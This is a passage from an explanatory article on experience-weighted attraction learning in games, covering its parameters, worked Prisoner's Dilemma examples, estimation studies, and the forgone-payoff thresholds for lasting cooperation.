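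The lock-in parameter κ works through the experience weight N. When κ = 0, N grows with experience, and dividing by it keeps each attraction an average. When κ = 1, N stays at 1 and attractions accumulate. For example, if φ = 0.9 and a player chooses an action every round that always pays 3, its attraction approaches 3 when κ = 0 and 30 when κ = 1. It reaches the higher level because each round adds 3 to the attraction and removes only a tenth of its previous total.

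Logit choice depends on the difference between attractions, so this has a large effect on behaviour. With λ = 1, a player chooses the action with the higher attraction 73% of the time when the attractions differ by 1 point, and more than 99.99% of the time when they differ by 10. Players who accumulate attractions can therefore lock in to one action and almost never try the other. Camerer and colleagues compare this to the distinction in machine learning between exploring the options and exploiting one that seems good.

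Unless κ = 0 and φ = 1, N eventually settles at

N* = 1 / [1 − (1 − κ) × φ].

Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*, treat N as constant from the start because for many parameter values it reaches N* within two or three rounds. But it can take longer. The distance to N* is multiplied by (1 − κ) × φ each round, so with κ = 0 and φ = 0.9 it takes between six and seven rounds to halve, and N would still be rising at the end of a ten-round experiment.

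Once N is constant, the update becomes simpler:

Q(t) = φ × Q(t − 1) + payoff term / N*.

From then on, κ affects only the scale of the attractions, and a change in λ can cancel that effect. With φ = 0.9, for instance, a player with κ = 0 and λ = 10 eventually behaves just like one with κ = 1 and λ = 1. κ and λ are therefore hard to estimate separately from the later rounds of an experiment.

The starting value N(0) measures how firmly a player holds their initial attractions. If κ = 0, φ = 1 and N(0) = 1, the first round's payoff term and the initial attraction have equal weight in the new attraction. With the same κ and φ but N(0) = 9, the payoff term has a tenth of the weight. Camerer and colleagues found that N(0) makes little difference to how well the model fits, and set it to 1.

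A belief learner's initial attractions must be expected payoffs under some belief. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect must start with an attraction of 1.5 to cooperating and 3 to defecting. EWA allows any starting values, including 10 for each action, which no belief could produce.

The original 1999 version of *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* uses a separate decay rate for experience, ρ, instead of κ, so that N(t) = ρ × N(t − 1) + 1. The two parameters are related by ρ = (1 − κ) × φ, or κ = 1 − ρ/φ. Attractions are averages when ρ = φ (κ = 0) and accumulate when ρ = 0 (κ = 1).

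### One round of mutual cooperation

Suppose Ann has no experience of the game. Both of her attractions are 0, so she is equally likely to cooperate or defect. N(0) and λ are both 1. She and her partner both cooperate, and she receives 3. Defecting would have earned her 5, so the payoff term is 3 for cooperating and 5δ for defecting.

| δ | Payoff term of C | Payoff term of D | Probability that Ann cooperates next, κ = 1 | Probability that Ann cooperates next, κ = 0 and φ = 0.9 |
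|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 95% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 62% | 57% |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 12% | 26% |

With κ = 1, the attractions equal the payoff terms. At δ = 0.5, for example, the attraction of cooperating is half a point higher than that of defecting, so Ann cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp[−0.5]), or 62%. With κ = 0 and φ = 0.9, N(1) is 1.9, so Ann divides both terms by 1.9 and her probability of cooperating stays closer to 50%.

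A single round of mutual cooperation thus makes Ann much more likely to cooperate if she ignores forgone payoffs, and much less likely to do so if she gives them full weight. At δ = 0.6 the two terms are equal, so her probability of cooperating stays at 50%.

These numbers depend on where zero falls on the payoff scale. Suppose the experimenter adds 10 points to every payoff, so that Ann receives 13 and would have received 15 for defecting. The gain from defecting is still 2. At δ = 1, Ann's choice does not change, because both attractions rise by 10. But at δ = 0.5 the terms become 13 and 7.5, and with κ = 1 Ann cooperates more than 99% of the time. Adding a positive constant to every payoff favours whichever action the player chose, unless forgone payoffs count in full.

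Camerer and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the lowest payoff in the game from every payoff, so that the worst possible result counts as 0. This is convenient, but it also rules out disappointment. After mutual defection, a player receives 1 and would have received 0 for cooperating, so defection gains a point and cooperation gains nothing, whatever δ is.

If Ann instead measured payoffs against an aspiration level of 2, mutual defection would count as −1 for defecting and −2δ for cooperating. With δ = 0, she would move towards cooperation, as players in the Bush-Mosteller model do. Standard EWA has no aspiration level, so its reinforcement is closer to Roth and Erev's rule and cannot lead players out of mutual defection in this way.

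### A mixture of attractions

We can write the payoff terms of both actions as a single formula. Let I be 1 for the action the player chose and 0 for the other. Then

payoff term = [δ + (1 − δ) × I] × payoff.

Rearranging this gives

payoff term = (1 − δ) × (I × payoff) + δ × payoff.

A reinforcement learner adds I × payoff, which is the received payoff for the chosen action and zero for the other. A belief learner adds the payoff of each action, chosen or not. The EWA payoff term is a weighted average of the two, with weight 1 − δ on the reinforcement amount and δ on the belief amount. After Ann's round of mutual cooperation with δ = 0.5, the term is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 3 for cooperating and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for defecting.

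The same split holds for the attractions themselves after any number of rounds. To get a new attraction, a player multiplies the old attraction by one number and the payoff term by another, then adds the results. Neither number depends on δ. If the attractions were a mixture of the two kinds before the round, they are still the same mixture after it:

Q = (1 − δ) × Q with δ = 0 + δ × Q with δ = 1.

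Suppose that Ann cooperates again in the second round but her partner defects. She receives 0 and would have received 1 for defecting. With κ = 1 and φ = 0.9, her attractions are:

| δ | C after round 1 | D after round 1 | C after round 2 | D after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.7 | 5.5 |

In every column, the middle row is the average of the other two. So when φ, κ, N(0) and the initial attractions are held fixed, EWA is an exact linear mixture of a learner with δ = 0 and a learner with δ = 1.

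This is true only if all three rows describe the same history of play. Ann would probably have defected in the second round if δ had been 1, and then she would have had a different experience to learn from. So we can't predict how an EWA learner will behave over many rounds by simulating a reinforcement learner and a belief learner separately and averaging the results.

The probabilities of cooperating don't average this way either. After the first round, with κ = 1, Ann cooperates with a probability of 95% if δ = 0, 12% if δ = 1, and 62% if δ = 0.5, which is above the midpoint of 54%. Logit choice averages the logarithms of the odds instead. The odds of cooperating are about 20 to 1 at δ = 0 and 0.14 to 1 at δ = 1. The square root of their product gives odds of 1.65 to 1, or a probability of 62%.

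Camerer and colleagues interpret the mixture psychologically, as a fast, automatic process that reinforces whatever the player just did and a slower, more deliberate one that compares it with what other actions would have earned. Very roughly, δ represents the strength of the slower process, so a player under time pressure might have a δ close to 0. The algebra is compatible with this account but doesn't support it over others, because a single process that counts every payoff, but discounts payoffs from actions not taken, would produce the same attractions.

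There is better evidence against the extreme case in which only received payoffs matter. People who learned purely by reinforcement would never use the full payoff table, so knowing it would not change how they played. Camerer and colleagues report that every study that tested this prediction rejected it.

### The cube of special cases

Since δ, φ and κ each run from 0 to 1, every version of EWA corresponds to a point in a cube. Several older learning rules lie on its edges and corners:

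| δ | κ | φ | Learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Any value | Cumulative reinforcement |
| 0 | 0 | Any value | Average reinforcement |
| 1 | 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Weighted fictitious play |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Fictitious play |
| 1 | Any value | 0 | Cournot rule |
| 1 | 1 | Above 0 | Cumulative reinforcement of both actions |

Cumulative reinforcement with φ = 1 adds up received payoffs exactly as Roth and Erev's simplest rule does, but the player then chooses differently. With attractions of 13 for cooperating and 10 for defecting, Roth and Erev's player cooperates 57% of the time, while a logit player with λ = 1 would cooperate 95% of the time. Camerer and Ho allow choice rules other than logit, so EWA can accommodate both.

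Under average reinforcement, an action's attraction is an average over all rounds, not just those in which the player chose it, because the action gets a payoff term of 0 in every other round. If one action always pays 5 and another always pays 2, and a player chooses the first in one round out of five and the second in the other four, their attractions are about 1 and 1.6 when φ is close to 1. The player finds the worse action more attractive simply because they choose it more often. At δ = 1, the attractions would be 5 and 2.

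In the model in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (2023), players choose each action in some share of the rounds before they update their attractions. They update each action's attraction in proportion to how often they chose it when the forgone-payoff weight is 0, and update every attraction in full when the weight is 1.

Weighted fictitious play lies on the edge where δ = 1 and κ = 0, which runs from the Cournot rule at φ = 0 to ordinary fictitious play at φ = 1. When φ = 0, the learner has no memory, N is always 1 and κ has no effect, so a learner with δ = 1 follows the Cournot rule at any value of κ. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues add that strict best response also requires an infinite λ.

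The corner where δ, κ and φ are all 1 matches none of the learning theories that Camerer and Ho brought together. A player there gives forgone payoffs full weight, as a belief learner does, but adds payoffs up instead of averaging them. After five rounds in which the partner has cooperated three times, cooperating has an attraction of 9 and defecting has 17, compared with 1.8 and 3.4 in fictitious play. Both attractions are five times as large, so the player prefers defecting much more strongly. With λ = 1, the player cooperates 0.03% of the time, instead of 17%. In effect, this is a belief learner who becomes more decisive with every round. Computer scientists call this rule the multiplicative weights method, because each round multiplies the relative probability of an action by exp(λ × payoff).

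Researchers have since studied much more complicated games on the edge where δ and κ are both 1, because the equations are simpler there. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated pairs of players with 50 possible actions each and randomly generated payoffs. Some pairs settled on fixed strategies, while others cycled endlessly or behaved chaotically. Players were more likely to settle when they had short memories and when one player's gain was close to the other's loss.

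The Prisoner's Dilemma is much simpler. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues class it as a game with a dominant action, in which players who respond sharply to payoffs converge on a single outcome close to the Nash equilibrium. They assume that players meet many times between updates and that δ = 1. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, λ = 1 and any φ below 1, their equations imply that averaging players eventually cooperate 23% of the time, as logit players with accurate beliefs do. If attractions accumulate instead and φ = 0.9, players cooperate about once in 22,000 rounds.

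## How much weight people give to forgone payoffs

Researchers who fit EWA to people's choices usually find that people give forgone payoffs some weight, but less than received ones. In *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, Camerer and Ho fit the model to three sets of experimental data, and their estimates of the forgone-payoff weight δ were generally around 0.5. The decay φ was between about 0.8 and 1. The lock-in parameter κ varied over its whole range, so attractions behaved like averages in some games and accumulated in others.

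EWA includes reinforcement learning and belief learning as special cases, so it can always fit a set of choices at least as well as either one. To make the comparison fair, Camerer and Ho estimated the parameters on part of the data and used them to predict the rest. EWA generally predicted better than both, although belief learning did better in some constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

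In 2002, Camerer, Ho and Chong surveyed estimates from 31 data sets. φ was around 0.9, and δ was mostly between 0.5 and 1. But δ was close to 0 in games with only mixed equilibria, such as rock-paper-scissors, where players have to randomise to avoid being predictable. This is hard to reconcile with the success of belief learning in some constant-sum games, many of which have only mixed equilibria. In 11 comparisons on new data, EWA predicted better than reinforcement learning every time and better than belief learning nine times.

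One experiment that Camerer and colleagues analysed shows why a model that gives forgone payoffs full weight can mispredict choices. Seven players each chose a number from 1 to 14, and their payoffs depended on their own number and the group's median. In one equilibrium everyone chooses 3 and earns 60 cents, and in the other everyone chooses 12 and earns 112 cents. At either equilibrium, a player who deviates by one number loses 2 cents. A belief learner with logit choice responds only to that 2-cent difference, so choices should spread equally around 3 and 12, but they clustered more tightly around 12.

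EWA predicts this pattern. With δ = 0.5, a player at the higher equilibrium adds 112 to the attraction of choosing 12 and 55 to the attraction of choosing 11, a gap of 57. At the lower equilibrium, the player adds 60 to the attraction of choosing 3 and 29 to the attraction of choosing 2, a gap of 31.

### How choices reveal δ

Researchers can't observe δ directly, so they use maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the value that makes people's actual choices most probable. Take Ann's two rounds from the previous section, with κ = 1 and φ = 0.9. She cooperated in both, while her partner cooperated and then defected. Suppose she defects in the third round.

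| δ | Probability that Ann cooperates in round 2 | Probability that she defects in round 3 | Probability of both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 6% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 51% | 32% |
| 1 | 12% | 94% | 11% |

Of these three values, 0.5 fits Ann's choices best. With real data, researchers search over all the parameters at once, using every player's choices in every round. They add up the logarithms of the probabilities of those choices instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. The total is called the log-likelihood, and the closer it is to zero, the better the fit.

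The most useful rounds for estimating δ are those in which players receive the same payoff but forgo different ones. The patent race, a game several studies below use, produces many such rounds. One player has five units to invest and the other has four. Whoever invests more wins a prize of 10, neither wins if they tie, and both keep what they did not invest. Zhu, Walsh and Hsu (2012), in *Neuroeconomic Measures of Social Decision-Making Across the Lifespan*, give the example of a player who invests all five units and wins. If the opponent invested four, no other choice would have paid more. If the opponent invested nothing, the player could have invested one unit and finished with 14. A pure reinforcement learner reacts the same way in both cases, whereas a player with a high δ becomes more inclined to invest one unit after the second.

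Some rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma provide no information about δ. Mutual defection changes the attractions in the same way whatever δ is, so the probability that a pair defects in every round is the same for any δ, provided their initial attractions don't depend on it.

Cabrales and García-Fontes (2000), in *Estimating learning models from experimental data*, describe a more general version of this problem. If one action is strictly dominant and players respond very sharply to payoffs, they will always choose it, whatever their values of δ and φ. Researchers can estimate how people learn only if behaviour changes, and in simple games people may work out what to do almost immediately.

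### Can researchers tell the rules apart?

In *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, Salmon (2001) tested four estimation methods by simulating players who followed a known rule and checking whether each method identified it. All four had difficulty. The rules were hard to tell apart in games with two players and two actions, although Salmon could recover δ. A good estimate of δ may therefore reveal more about how people learn than a small difference in fit between two models.

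Salmon later designed experiments to collect other kinds of evidence. In these experiments, reported in *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, people seemed to change their decision rules as they played. If they did, a single δ for a whole session averages over several ways of learning.

Short experiments make estimation harder. Cabrales and García-Fontes simulated experiments of 30 to 50 rounds, a typical length, and found that ignoring differences between players could seriously bias the estimates. They could not estimate the initial experience weight N(0), or the rate at which experience decays, with reasonable precision. That decay rate and φ together determine κ, so estimates of κ deserve less trust than estimates of δ.

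Players with identical parameters can lock in to different equilibria by chance, and estimates based on their later play can remain biased however long the experiment runs. Cabrales and García-Fontes found little or no bias, even in short experiments, when they assumed that each player's parameters come from a common distribution and estimated that distribution instead of the individual values. However, they assumed a particular form for the distribution and did not test every plausible set of values.

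### What happens when people differ

Early studies usually estimated one set of parameters for everyone, which can make people look more like reinforcement learners than they are. Suppose half of a group cooperates in 80% of rounds and the other half in 20%, and nobody learns anything. Then 68% of the people who cooperated in the last round will cooperate in the next one, compared with 32% of those who defected.

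If a researcher assumes that everyone is alike, cooperating will seem to make people more likely to cooperate again. Reinforcement learning can reproduce this pattern because a positive payoff strengthens the action a player just took, but belief learning can't because a belief learner's attractions don't depend on their own past choices. The researcher's estimate of δ is therefore too low.

Wilcox (2006), in *Theories of Learning in Games and Heterogeneity Bias*, showed that pooling data from people who learn differently can severely bias both comparisons of how well models fit and estimates of how much each kind of learning contributes to a combined model. Letting parameters vary between people greatly reduces the bias, even if the researcher assumes the wrong distribution. There is no standard correction for older estimates because the size of the bias depends on how much people differ.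 But the bias is more likely to make a pooled estimate of 0.5 too low than too high.

*Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) reviews research on learning in games but leaves out most of the work on fitting models to experiments. Fudenberg and Levine left it out mainly to save space, but they also cited Salmon's and Wilcox's findings.

Estimating the parameters separately for each person avoids the pooling problem. Ho, Wang and Camerer did this in *Individual Differences in EWA Learning with Partial Payoff Information*, for games where players knew only the possible values of their forgone payoffs. The players fell into two groups, and neither group matched pure reinforcement or pure belief learning.

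Zhu and colleagues had 30 younger adults (average age 23) and 29 older adults (average age 64) play the patent race for 80 rounds in each role. The average δ was 0.48 for the younger adults and 0.28 for the older adults, while φ was similar, at 0.88 and 0.85. About half of the older adults seemed to learn only from received payoffs, and the rest had δ values similar to those of the younger adults.

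The difference in average δ was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.065), but the difference between the two distributions was (p = 0.005). The older adults also repeated their previous investment more often (60% of rounds versus 44%). A habit of repeating choices could look like reinforcement in these estimates, so a low δ does not prove that a person ignored what they could have earned.

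The patent race has only mixed equilibria, but the younger adults' average of 0.48 is also well above the near-zero values in the 2002 survey for such games. Pooling may explain part of the gap, though the games and participants differed too.

### Estimating individuals and the group together

Separate estimates avoid the pooling bias but can be very noisy, because each person makes a limited number of choices. A hierarchical Bayesian model is a compromise that estimates each person's parameters and their distribution in the group at the same time. The less information someone's choices contain about δ, the more their estimate moves towards the group's average. The model gives a probability distribution over plausible values of each parameter.

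*A Hierarchical Bayesian Implementation of the Experience-Weighted Attraction Model* (Zhang, Chandra and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to 42 people who played the patent race on two days, once in each role. The method balanced fit and complexity better than using a single set of parameters for everyone or estimating them separately for each person and session.

They then simulated players with known parameters and tried to recover them. When the players differed from one another, the average errors were:

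| Parameter | One value for everyone | Separate estimates | Hierarchical estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| φ | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Decay of experience, ρ | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Sensitivity, λ | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

The single-value method's 95% intervals for δ were also far too narrow. They contained a player's true value only 14% of the time, whereas the hierarchical intervals always did. But when all the simulated players had the same parameters, the single-value method recovered δ almost exactly, while the hierarchical method was off by 0.05 on average.

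The results are encouraging, but the simulated players followed the EWA rule exactly, with parameters taken from the hierarchical model's own estimates. The test shows how well the method works if EWA is the right model, and real people may learn in some other way.

Zhang and colleagues also found that δ varied with the role a person played, so it is not simply a personality trait. The same people played both roles in the patent race, but the odds δ/(1 − δ) differed about fourfold between the roles. People with a higher δ tended to have a lower φ (correlation −0.65), meaning that they paid more attention to forgone payoffs but discounted the past faster. φ and the decay of experience had a correlation of 0.97, which helps explain why researchers have trouble estimating them separately.

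### Letting experience set the parameters

Self-tuning EWA replaces most of the parameters with formulas that depend on what has happened so far, leaving only the sensitivity λ free. Camerer and colleagues designed it to capture differences between games, people and stages of play without estimating new parameters each time.

The main formula measures how surprising the other player's latest action is. In a game with a pure equilibrium, one compares the share of rounds in which the other player has chosen each action, including the latest round, with what they did in the latest round alone. The surprise S is the sum of the squared differences. Then

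φ = 1 − S/2

δ = φ/W

where W is the number of actions that players use in equilibrium, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose a partner cooperates for nine rounds and then defects. Over the ten rounds, the shares of cooperation and defection are 0.9 and 0.1, while the latest round counts as 0 and 1. The surprise is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, which makes φ and δ both 0.19, so the player discards most of the past and learns mainly from received payoffs. If the partner had cooperated in all ten rounds, φ and δ would both be 1. The full model also blends φ with a starting value of 0.5, which matters most in the first few rounds. Another formula sets κ based on how unevenly the player has chosen among the actions.

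Camerer and colleagues tested the model on seven games, including the patent race and several coordination, pricing and guessing games. They estimated the free parameters from 70% of the participants and predicted the choices of the other 30%. The table shows the results when all games had to share the same parameters, except λ. A prediction counts as correct if the person chose the action with the highest predicted probability.

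| Model | Correct predictions | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Self-tuning EWA | 51% | −6,852 |
| EWA with estimated parameters | 49% | −7,100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 46% | −9,128 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 40% | −7,935 |

When the parameters were estimated separately for each game, ordinary EWA had the best log-likelihood in four games, reinforcement learning in two and self-tuning EWA in one. Self-tuning EWA is thus most useful for predicting behaviour across many games with little adjustment, while free parameters usually give a closer fit to a single game.

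Camerer and colleagues also calculated how much participants would have earned by following each model's advice, using parameters estimated from the other six games. In one guessing game, self-tuning EWA would have raised earnings by 50%, compared with 41% for ordinary EWA and 27% for belief learning. The gains were much smaller in most of the other games, and in one game, following any of the three models would have slightly reduced earnings.

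The formulas for δ are less convincing as psychology. They depend on the game's equilibrium, which people who learn by experience may not know. In the patent race, each player uses three investment levels in equilibrium, so the formulas cap δ at 1/3, well below the average of 0.48 among the younger adults. The model also makes δ and φ rise and fall together, while Zhang and colleagues found that people with a higher δ tended to have a lower φ. That correlation compares different people, so the two parameters could still move together within one person during play.

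### Evidence from brain damage

If people combine two kinds of learning, brain damage might impair one more than the other. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues tested this with the patent race in *Patients with basal ganglia damage show preserved learning in an economic game* (2019). Six participants had damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help people learn by trial and error. Another six had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, and 20 were healthy.

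Every participant played two versions of the game. In one, they faced choices that other people had made earlier. In the other, they had to beat a number from a computer without knowing how it was produced. Both versions used numbers from the same record of human choices, so they differed mainly in what participants knew about the numbers.

Healthy participants were more likely to switch after missing a larger possible payoff when they played against human choices. When they played against the computer's numbers, they responded to what they received but not to what they missed. This suggests that the weight people give to forgone payoffs depends on how they understand the situation as well as on the payoffs.

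Patients with basal ganglia damage learned normally when they played against human choices, and EWA explained their behaviour better than reinforcement learning alone. When they played against the computer's numbers, their choices showed no clear response to received or forgone payoffs. Patients with orbitofrontal damage responded to received payoffs in the computer version, but to neither kind of payoff when they played against human choices.

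This fits earlier brain scans, in which activity in part of the basal ganglia tracked both kinds of learning and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex tracked only belief learning. But the patient groups were very small, and the basal ganglia patients had damage on only one side of the brain, so the healthy side may have compensated. Zhu and colleagues also avoided basing their conclusions on δ, because estimates of it can be too high or too low when EWA fits a group badly.

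### Reasoning about the opponent

In EWA, players learn only from past rounds and don't consider that an opponent is also learning or may be trying to predict them. Camerer and colleagues tested an extension in which some players anticipate how the others will learn. They used a guessing game in which players choose numbers from 0 to 100 and try to come closest to a fixed fraction of the average. Players choose lower numbers as they learn, so a player who expects this can do better by choosing an even lower number.

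The extended model classified 77% of people who had already played one ten-round game as anticipating others' learning, compared with 24% of newcomers. For the experienced players, it predicted new data much better than the model without the extension (log-likelihood of −710 versus −925) and reduced the estimated δ, the weight on forgone payoffs, from 0.99 to 0.67. Some of the apparent attention to forgone payoffs may therefore have been reasoning about what others would do next.

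*A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026) presents CHASE, a more recent model that extends this approach by having players estimate how many steps ahead their opponent is thinking. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose Sally has often played paper. If Anne expects her to do so again, Anne plays scissors. If Sally expects that, she plays rock. An EWA learner in Sally's place would find rock attractive only if it would have done well against Anne's past moves, whereas a CHASE player can choose rock before Anne has ever played scissors.

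Buergi and colleagues compared CHASE with EWA, reinforcement learning, fictitious play and other models on nine data sets from variants of rock-paper-scissors, with 553 participants in total. CHASE explained people's choices best in all nine. Some participants played against computer opponents that used a simplified version of CHASE, which could have favoured the model, but it was also clearly the best when the opponents were human. In simulations, the comparison reliably distinguished CHASE from the other models but sometimes confused versions of EWA with reinforcement learning, much as in Salmon's tests 25 years earlier.

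Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found the same ranking for 184 people playing rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents, with CHASE fitting better than both ordinary and self-tuning EWA. EWA was not the best-fitting model for any of their three groups of AI players either. For one group, the best was fictitious play, a special case of EWA with fewer parameters.

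So EWA now ranks behind models of strategic reasoning in rock-paper-scissors, where players face the same opponent repeatedly and win by outguessing them. Its strongest results come from coordination, pricing and guessing games. Neither of the 2026 studies tested those games or the Prisoner's Dilemma.

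## How the forgone-payoff weight affects cooperation

A player who ignores forgone payoffs can come to prefer cooperation after a single round of mutual cooperation, while one who gives them full weight moves towards defection. Most estimates of people's forgone-payoff weight, δ, lie between these extremes of 0 and 1. Whether they can keep cooperating depends on how large δ can get before mutual cooperation breaks down.

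### The threshold for lasting cooperation

Suppose two players cooperate round after round. If attractions accumulate, each round adds R to the attraction of cooperating and δT to the attraction of defecting. The attraction of cooperating grows faster if R is greater than δT, which means δ must be below R/T. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, that threshold is 0.6. At δ = 0.7, the attraction of defecting grows by 3.5 a round and that of cooperating by 3, so the players eventually start to defect.

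This applies a more general conjecture by Camerer and colleagues that players can settle on an action that is not a best response only if its payoff exceeds δ times the best forgone payoff.

A low δ makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because mutual defection can last at any δ. Each round of mutual defection strengthens only defection. One player can't exploit the other forever unless δ = 0, because the cooperator receives nothing, while the cooperator's attraction to defecting grows by δ each round.

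Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, the published version of their 2017 paper, derived the same condition mathematically. They assumed that players never forget (φ = 1), that κ is above 0, and that players meet so many times between updates that each learns the other's exact probability of cooperating. When both players are close to full cooperation, the odds that either defects are multiplied in each update by

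exp[λ × κ × (δT − R)].

With λ and κ both 1 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this factor is 0.61 at δ = 0.5, so a 1% chance of defecting shrinks to about 0.6% after one update and about 0.4% after two. At δ = 0.7 the factor is 1.65, so even a very small chance of defecting grows.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Pangallo and colleagues use as an example, mutual cooperation is stable up to δ = 2/3 and mutual defection is stable at every δ. The payoffs in Cimini and Sánchez's network simulations also give a threshold of 2/3, because R is 1 and T is 3/2.

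### Getting to mutual cooperation

Being below the threshold helps only players who already cooperate often enough. Suppose both players cooperate with probability y. Cooperating earns 3y on average, and defecting earns 5y + (1 − y), or 1 + 4y. Each action's payoff counts in full when the player chooses that action and with weight δ when they don't. The average gains in attraction are therefore

gain for cooperating = [y + δ(1 − y)] × 3y

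gain for defecting = [(1 − y) + δy] × (1 + 4y).

At δ = 0.5 and y = 0.8, cooperating gains 2.16 and defecting gains 2.52, so both players drift towards defection. At y = 0.95, cooperating gains 2.78 and defecting still gains 2.52, so both drift towards full cooperation. The two gains are equal at y = 0.89, so cooperation grows only if the players already cooperate more often than that.

Players who learn from one round at a time can also reach lasting cooperation by chance. If both attractions start at 0, and λ, κ and φ are all 1, then after n rounds of mutual cooperation the attraction of cooperation exceeds that of defection by n × (3 − 5δ). The risk of defection shrinks as this gap grows, so some pairs never defect.

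| δ | Cooperation needed at the start, when players learn from averages | Chance that a pair starting at 50% cooperates in every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 or more | Growth is impossible | 0% |

The chance that a pair defects in every round is about 9% at any δ. The other pairs have a mixed start and may later settle on either outcome.

The effect of δ is abrupt for a single pair of players but gradual across a population. When players learn from averages and never forget, any two who start with the same probability of cooperating end up either almost always cooperating or almost always defecting, unless they start exactly at the balance point. In a population of such pairs with different starting points, the share that ends up cooperating falls as δ rises and reaches zero at the threshold.

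### The threshold depends on the payoff scale

Adding the same amount to every payoff moves the threshold, even though the gain from defecting stays the same. The table applies the condition to the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 after adding or subtracting a constant.

| Added to every payoff | T, R, P and S | Mutual cooperation can last if | Mutual defection can last if |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 15, 13, 11, 10 | δ is below 13/15, or 0.87 | δ has any value |
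| 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | δ is below 0.6 | δ has any value |
| −1 | 4, 2, 0, −1 | δ is below 0.5 | δ is above 0 |
| −2 | 3, 1, −1, −2 | δ is below 0.33 | δ is above 0.5 |

With 10 points added, even a player whose partner always defects may keep cooperating. The player receives 10 and would have received 11 for defecting, so cooperation gains more attraction than defection if δ is below 10/11. The added points favour whatever a player is already doing, whether that is cooperating or defecting.

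Subtracting 2 points has the opposite effect. It is the same as measuring payoffs against an aspiration level of 2, so mutual defection now disappoints both players. If δ is between 0.33 and 0.5, neither mutual cooperation, mutual defection, nor cooperation by only one player can last, so the players have to keep changing what they do.

A statement such as "people with δ = 0.5 can sustain cooperation" therefore means little without the payoff scale. Camerer and colleagues count the lowest payoff as 0, which makes the threshold (R − S)/(T − S). The threshold then stays at 0.6 for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, but rises from 0.67 to 0.75 for Cimini and Sánchez's payoffs.

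*Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* models players who try to coordinate with their neighbours. When players have good memories or high sensitivity, lowering δ may increase or decrease the number of patterns of behaviour they settle into, depending on whether the payoffs from failing to coordinate are sufficiently negative.

### Noise, decay and lock-in

If players never forget and κ is above 0, the lead of the more attractive action can grow without limit, and mistakes become ever rarer. If φ is below 1, the lead stops growing. After a long run of mutual cooperation with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it levels off at

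lead of cooperation = (3 − 5δ) × [1 − (1 − κ) × φ] / (1 − φ).

With δ = 0.5, φ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the attraction of cooperation ends up 5 points above that of defection when attractions accumulate (κ = 1), and each player cooperates 99.3% of the time. When attractions are averages (κ = 0), the gap is only half a point, and each player cooperates 62% of the time. In both cases δ is below the threshold of 0.6, but players whose attractions are averages can't keep cooperating for long.

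Even those who accumulate attractions have a problem. One of the two defects about once every 75 rounds, and that defection teaches the defector the wrong lesson. Suppose Ann and Bob have cooperated for so long that both have attractions of 30 for cooperating and 25 for defecting. Ann then defects. She receives 5 and would have received 3, so her new attractions are

cooperating = 0.9 × 30 + 0.5 × 3 = 28.5

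defecting = 0.9 × 25 + 5 = 27.5.

Ann's probability of cooperating falls from 99.3% to 73%. Bob's falls only to 98%, because he received nothing for cooperating and would have received just 1 point for defecting. Ann's gain from exploiting Bob therefore threatens their cooperation more than Bob's loss does.

Mistakes disturb mutual defection much less. With the same parameters, defection ends up 10 points ahead, and one player or the other cooperates only about once in 11,000 rounds. If Bob cooperates, he receives nothing and Ann receives 5, and both are still more than 99.99% likely to defect in the next round.

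At lower values of δ, cooperation is the more secure of the two. Each round of mutual cooperation adds R − δT to cooperation's lead, and each round of mutual defection adds P − δS to defection's lead. These are equal when

δ = (R − P) / (T − S),

which is 0.4 here. Below 0.4, players who are used to cooperating make fewer mistakes than players who are used to defecting. Unlike the threshold of 0.6, this value stays the same when one adds a constant to every payoff.

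Sensitivity, decay and lock-in can also lower the threshold itself. In the equations of Pangallo and colleagues, their long-run effect depends on a single number, which one could call the effective sensitivity:

effective sensitivity = λ × [1 − (1 − κ) × φ] / (1 − φ).

When κ = 0, this is just λ. When κ = 1 and φ = 0.9, it is 10λ. Solving the equations for two players who start out alike, again with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, gives these results:

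| Effective sensitivity | Highest δ at which frequent cooperation can last | Cooperation just below that δ | Cooperation just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | 21–23% at every δ |
| 3 | 0.34 | About 95% | About 4% |
| 10 | 0.50 | About 98% | Under 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 100% | 0% |

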